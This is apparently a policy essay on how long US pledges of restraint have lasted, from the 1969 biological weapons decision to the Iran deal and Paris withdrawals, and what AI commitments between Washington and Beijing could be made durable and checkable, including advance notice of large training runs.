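The Iran deal was a pledge of restraint in a looser sense. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program, and the United States agreed not to use sanctions it could otherwise have imposed. China was also a party, along with Britain, France, Germany and Russia, so Chinese officials had an unusually close view of what happened.

Obama made the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Republicans in Congress opposed it almost unanimously. In March 2015, four months before negotiators finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

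By January 2016 Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed some 13,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. After UN inspectors confirmed these physical changes, Obama lifted the sanctions, mostly by signing waivers and revoking executive orders.

Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, less than 28 months after it took effect. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Trump's own officials had certified this to Congress twice. He objected to the terms, including that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. The United States restored all the sanctions it had lifted within 180 days.

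Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year before it began to exceed them. The US State Department cites the inspectors' estimate that in October 2024 Iran had 5,807 kg of enriched uranium in the form used for enrichment, nearly 30 times what the deal allowed. Of this, 182 kg was enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. By early 2026, new talks had failed and the United States and Israel had taken coordinated action against Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

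This is the most damaging of the five cases for American credibility. The other side had complied with the deal and inspectors had confirmed it, but an American president ended the deal anyway, as his party had said he might.

### Paris, twice in and twice out

On 3 September 2016, in Hangzhou, Obama and Xi Jinping announced together that their countries were joining the Paris climate agreement. Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. He could join on his own authority because countries set their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them. In the last hours of the negotiations, American diplomats had insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", since a binding duty would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

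The costs would have fallen mainly on American industries and consumers. Obama was relying on a rule for power stations that never took effect because the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016. Other countries could check American emissions fairly well from published statistics on fuel use.

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement and would immediately stop carrying it out. The agreement's rules delayed the formal exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost, so the United States remained a member for more than three years after he had abandoned the policy. Biden rejoined 15 weeks after the exit. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Executive Order 14110, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

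China stayed in the Paris Agreement throughout. In September 2020, when the United States was weeks from leaving, Xi announced a new goal of carbon neutrality before 2060. China probably did this because cleaner air and exports of solar panels and electric cars benefit it whatever Washington does. China may therefore maintain its own restraint after an American reversal if that restraint serves its interests.

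### Why some lasted

| Pledge | What the United States gave up | Could rivals check it? | Response | Support in both parties? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 (memorandum, then treaty) | All its biological weapons | Hardly | A treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | Yes | In force |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 (speech) | Thousands of short-range weapons | Hardly | Gorbachev followed in eight days, but Russian compliance is disputed | Yes | In force, but Congress has ordered a new missile |
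| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 (announcement) | One kind of test | Easily | 37 countries joined by January 2025, without China or Russia | No open dispute | Apparently in force |
| Iran deal, 2015 (political agreement) | Use of sanctions | Easily | Iran dismantled equipment first | No | Ended in 2018 |
| Paris agreement, 2016 (executive agreement) | Some emissions | Fairly well | China joined and stayed | No | Ended in 2017, resumed in 2021, ended again in 2025 |
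| AI order, 2023 (executive order) | No capability | No | None requested | No | Ended in 2025 |

Legal form explains little here. A speech has lasted 35 years, while an international agreement with a formal exit procedure failed twice.

Quick reciprocity does not explain much either. Iran reciprocated before the United States had done anything, and the deal still collapsed. The Soviet Union never honestly reciprocated Nixon's pledge, and the pledge survived. The other side's response matters a great deal to whether a pledge makes anyone safer, but it seems to have had little effect on whether Washington kept its word.

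Destroying weapons slows a later president or Congress that wants to change course, but doesn't prevent the change. Trump proposed a new nuclear cruise missile in 2018, and the Navy may field one in 2032. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated the cost at $10 billion for the first ten years. A rival would have about 14 years' warning, whereas the United States restored sanctions on Iran in six months.

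Support from the other party and the low military value of what was given up both match the outcomes in all five cases, so it is hard to say which matters more. They are also connected, because a pledge that gives up little of military value leaves the other party little to oppose. For example, the Pentagon would have resisted a ban on all anti-satellite weapons, and Republicans would probably have taken its side.

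Past pledges give little reason to expect a unilateral American slowdown in AI. The presidential promises that lasted covered weapons the country could do without, and the White House does not think it can do without frontier AI. A promise not to use AI for a narrow military purpose that few commanders want would be much more consistent with this record.

### The 2023 order on the same scale

Executive Order 14110 helps separate the two explanations. It required reports and gave up no capability, so if a light burden were enough to make a policy last, the order should have survived. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Its opponents thought it burdensome, but Republican opposition predicted its fate better than the size of the burden did, as it had with the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement.

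The order also differed in kind from the other five. It asked nothing of China, and China did nothing in return, so China lost nothing when Trump revoked it. Iran had given up uranium and centrifuges relying on an American promise, so the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal is far stronger evidence than the 2025 revocation about whether the United States keeps its word to a rival. China was a party to that deal, and the revocation nearly seven years later can have taught its officials little new about American reliability.

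### Weapons are easier to count than models

Five well-known cases are a small and biased sample. People remember pledges that worked or failed dramatically, and there may be dozens of minor ones that presidents kept or forgot. The two oldest cases also date from a time when the parties disagreed less about foreign policy.

The comparison is weakest for verification. Inspectors in Iran could report its stock of most highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, even while Iran was obstructing some of their work. Nobody can measure another country's AI models that way. Satellites can photograph a data center, but the images can't show whether a training run inside it breaks a promise. Unlike an artillery shell, a model can be copied, so inspectors who watched a government delete one would still not know whether someone had kept a copy.

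Even weapons are harder to count than this contrast suggests. For several years, American intelligence estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear warheads. In 2026, the US government published its estimate of Russia's whole arsenal for the first time in more than three decades, putting it at about 4,600 warheads (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

Biological weapons are probably the closest match to AI, because the same laboratories and skills serve medicine and war, and the work is easy to hide. The United States kept its pledge on biological weapons more faithfully than its other pledges of restraint, while the Soviet Union cheated on the largest scale. There is somewhat more hope of detecting cheating on AI, since training a frontier model takes many chips and a great deal of electricity, while a germ weapons program needs only modest buildings.

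Presidents gave up germ weapons in 1969 and nuclear artillery in 1991, when each was losing military value. Frontier AI is gaining value quickly, so a promise about it that requires little sacrifice when a president makes it may require a large one a few years later.

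## Which instruments would be harder to reverse?

A federal statute would be the hardest American promise to reverse, but Congress has not passed one that limits AI development. Three states have frontier AI laws that no president can cancel, though these mostly require companies to disclose information. The understandings between American presidents and Xi Jinping are the only instruments addressed to China, and either side could drop them at any time. For the next few years the best option is probably a series of small matched steps that each side can check, because such steps depend much less on promises lasting.

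| Instrument | What it takes to reverse | What Beijing can see | Restraint or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' understandings | A decision by either leader | The announcement, but little of the compliance | Mostly talks and warnings, plus a narrow limit on nuclear decisions |
| State frontier AI laws | A vote in each state, a court ruling or an act of Congress | Published safety frameworks | Mostly disclosure |
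| Federal statute | Another statute, though a president may not enforce it | The text and any public reports | Either, depending on the text |
| Treaty | Probably notice from the president alone | The text, plus inspections if agreed | Either, depending on the text |
| Matched notices of training runs | One missed notice | Every declared run | Disclosure first, possibly delay later |

### Two sets of records

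In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. It also has some support in American law. In the annual defense act, which Biden signed five weeks later, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Trump could not undo that declaration by cancelling Biden's national security memorandum in 2026, but it is only a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

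The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that detects incoming missiles or advises commanders. An article from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and urges the two sides to find red lines both can accept. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, so neither can tell whether the other is keeping its word.

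Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI after the one in May 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

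At the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments set a date for the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue seventh and says that the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), uses nearly the same words. The main difference is that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

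The governments differed more about the purpose of the talks. Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House, Xi then called for safeguards, The Business Times reported, so Trump's account of the Chinese position was at best incomplete. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

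Neither record defines an incident, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is hard to tell when a promise this vague has been broken, so China could learn little from seeing it kept.

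Some people close to the Chinese side wanted more detail. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two countries should agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Its post, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites a person involved in the negotiations who said there had been very little time in September and the two sides planned to discuss concrete problems in November.

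### Has the dialogue met?

China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a state broadcaster's report that Wallstreetcn also carried. That would explain why both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share testing methods. On 24 November, after the summit, the law scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The caption above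 his article still listed the next round for November. No separate round seems to have been publicly reported by early December, though officials may have met quietly or counted the summit as the round.

The choice of negotiators may also make the dialogue easier to lose. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier round, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs, took over the AI talks, and the Chinese ministry said follow-up work would continue within the trade talks. If the tariff truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too, even if neither government had any complaint about AI.

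The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued such working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

The records differ much more after the leaders' November meeting. Trump spoke of joint guardrails, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne, Bessent counted the agreement to keep humans involved in military AI decisions among the trip's major achievements.

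The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version, but it is Xi's proposal, not an agreement. Xinhua was willing to report agreements, since the same account records one on a plan for building "strategic stability". Perhaps Chinese officials thought the military point too informal to record, or perhaps Bessent described a friendly exchange as a deal.

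Beijing can hardly rely on an American promise that the Chinese government has not recorded, and Washington cannot easily complain if China ignores it. The 2024 statement is therefore the firmest of the three understandings, even though Biden made it two months before leaving office.

### Laws that a president cannot cancel

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

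New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban, closer to California's law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

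None of these laws caps training, but California's does restrain developers slightly. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company had promised not to release a model that could help build a biological weapon, the state could fine it for releasing one. The company could avoid the fine by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so a rival would at least see that it had dropped the promise.

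Trump tried to weaken state AI laws in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules. He gave the same reason as in January, to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI.

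He had to use these indirect methods because an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The US Constitution places itself, federal laws and treaties above state law, but does not mention presidential orders. A president can displace state law only by using a power that comes from one of those sources. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because Congress had never made the ruling binding in American courts.

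The Justice Department can still win a case by persuading a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal one or unduly burdens trade between states. But Illinois passed its law seven months after Trump signed the order, so the threat of lawsuits did not deter every legislature.

A new president would have to fight three state AI laws separately, but Congress could override all three at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws, which suggests that an override would not be easy to pass.

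Chinese officials can read the companies' frameworks online, which makes these laws more visible than Biden's confidential reports. But officials can learn little from them about American intentions towards China, because states do not make foreign policy. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could go first in building trust and institutions with China while Washington moved slowly. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign powers. However, California has signed non-binding climate memoranda with Chinese authorities and could perhaps do the same for exchanges on AI testing.

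### Congress and the veto

Several bills before Congress in late 2026 would bind developers more firmly than anything a president has ordered. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill could delay a release, but it would not limit training.

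Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

Not all the bills would reassure China. Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. Congress can make competition hard to reverse too, as it did when it ordered a new nuclear cruise missile against Biden's wishes.

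All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats won both houses in November and can reintroduce the bills they support. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

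Congress can get around this by attaching AI provisions to a law that the president needs, such as the annual defense act, which is how the statement on nuclear decisions became law. Trump vetoed the defense act in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days, the only override of his first term.

Repealing a law that limits AI would require the president's agreement or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which makes laws hard to pass and hard to repeal. China could therefore expect a statute to outlast a change of party in the White House, unless the same election gave the new president large majorities in Congress.

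A statute may go unenforced, however, as Beijing saw with TikTok. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the delay until a deal closed a year later. A president who disliked a limit on AI training could try the same thing. Congress could make that harder by letting someone other than the Justice Department sue to enforce it.

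### Treaties are hard to join and easy to leave

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need support from both parties. That support might help it last, since pledges that one party opposed from the start have not lasted well.

Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and presidents have long done it alone. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Trump left two more arms control treaties in 2019 and 2020. Beijing has gained from this power. When Jimmy Carter recognized the People's Republic, he ended the American defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Senators sued, but in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed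 the case without ruling on whether he had the authority to end the treaty.

A treaty is harder to make than a statute and probably easier for one president to abandon. It still has some advantages over the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement, from which Trump withdrew. It can provide for inspections, and its notice period gives the other side time to react. Congress could also write the treaty's limits into a statute, which would stay in force if a president left the treaty. In 2023 Congress tried a stronger measure for NATO, barring presidents from leaving without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on that law.

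### An exchange that both sides could check

The two governments could start with advance notice of large training runs, a smaller step than a limit. Each would tell the other 30 days before one of its developers began a run of more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in Biden's order. The notice would include the developer, site, start date, number of chips and expected length of the run, but not the model's design, training data or weights.

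The other side could do a rough check. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 9 × 10^14 at a realistic 40% of full speed. With 200,000 such chips, a run of 10^27 operations would take

10^27 / (200,000 × 9 × 10^14) ≈ 5.6 million seconds, or about 64 days.

The chips and their cooling would draw very roughly 300 megawatts. Satellite pictures could show whether the site had power lines and cooling equipment on that scale. If it looked like a 50-megawatt site, the notice would be wrong.

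The exchange could then grow in stages:

1. Each side sends notice of one run that it planned anyway.
2. Each lets the other's inspectors visit the declared site once, to count racks of chips and read the electricity meters.
3. Each delays its next declared run by 30 days.

Only the last stage, the delay, requires restraint. In the earlier stages, the two sides disclose information so that each can find out whether the other keeps small promises before either makes a larger one. If the United States stopped after the visits, China would have given away some information but lost no development time.

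A missed notice, a refused visit or evidence of an undeclared run would end the exchange. A new president would also end it by stopping the notices. China would find out when the next large American run became public without prior notice, and could then stop sending its own notices.

Undeclared training runs would be the hardest to detect, because a data center serving millions of users looks much like one training a model, and a developer could split a run across several sites or rent chips in a third country. Random visits would help a little. If China had 20 data centers large enough for such a run, and American inspectors visited one at random each month, the chance that they would visit the site of a secret two-month run while it was underway would be 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. Over six such runs in a row, the chance of at least one such visit would be 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%. Inspections on this scale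 might deter repeated cheating but not a single secret run, and only if inspectors could recognize a run when they saw it.

The US government would itself also need to know about the training runs. Trump's June 2026 testing order is voluntary and does not cover companies' training plans, and the state laws do not require advance notice of training. To get this information, a president would need the companies' consent, a new law or another compulsory survey like Biden's. Congress could play a modest role by passing such a law, which would be useful whatever happened with China.

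Rivals have kept up a similar exchange for decades. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union made an executive agreement, without a Senate vote, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including in tests. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it warned the United States before test-firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Missile launches are far easier to detect than training runs, but the American and Chinese governments are both familiar with the idea of notifying a rival.

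Bessent's plans for the dialogue come close to this. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would show a rival how a country tests its models but, unlike a notice, not what it is about to train.

### Would going first hand China an advantage?

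Many Americans would object that a country that binds itself first gives its rival an advantage and gets nothing in return. If Congress capped training and China did not, American developers would have to stay under the cap while lawmakers debated repeal. The difficulty of repealing the law would make the promise credible, but it would also make the mistake slow to correct.

This is a strong objection to a unilateral cap. Congress could reduce the danger by making the cap apply only while China observed the same limit. But somebody would have to decide whether China was complying, and if that were the president, he or she could escape the cap by refusing to confirm that it was. A 2015 law required presidents to certify Iran's compliance with the nuclear deal every 90 days. Trump refused to do so in October 2017, although Iran was still keeping to the limits.

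A cap that lapsed after a year unless Congress renewed it might work better. The United States could lose at most a year, and China would know how long the promise was meant to last. That may be enough for a first step, though it would not reassure a government planning for the 2030s.

The objection is much weaker against notices. They would slow nobody down, and journalists already report many details of the largest American data centers. American developers probably carry out more of these runs, so Washington would send more notices than it received. But it knows less about Chinese runs than about those of its own companies, so even a few Chinese notices could be useful.

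### Can Beijing keep its own promises?

The other common objection is that China is no more believable than the United States. Xi faces no election that could end his promises and, since 2018, no term limit. But no independent court or opposition party can hold him to them, and the Chinese press cannot expose a violation. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China had no intention of militarizing the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Within three years, American officials reported Chinese missiles there. China replied that the weapons were defensive and that American patrols had made them necessary. If the State Department is right that China has had a secret germ weapons program, that is a worse precedent.

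An American promise may end because a new president rejects it, usually in public, whereas a Chinese promise is more likely to end because the same leaders change their minds, perhaps in secret. Chinese officials can therefore expect the risk to be highest around American elections, but American officials have no similar date to watch.

China has one advantage in carrying out a deal. Since 2023, its regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules mostly concern political content, but they give Beijing an established way to hold back a release. Washington has no such power and would have to create one.

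Small matched steps suit both problems because neither government has to trust the other beyond the next notice or visit. They would work least well for military data centers, which neither country is likely to let the other inspect. If the most worrying training moved there, each side would learn less and less from the other's notices, even though they still arrived on time.
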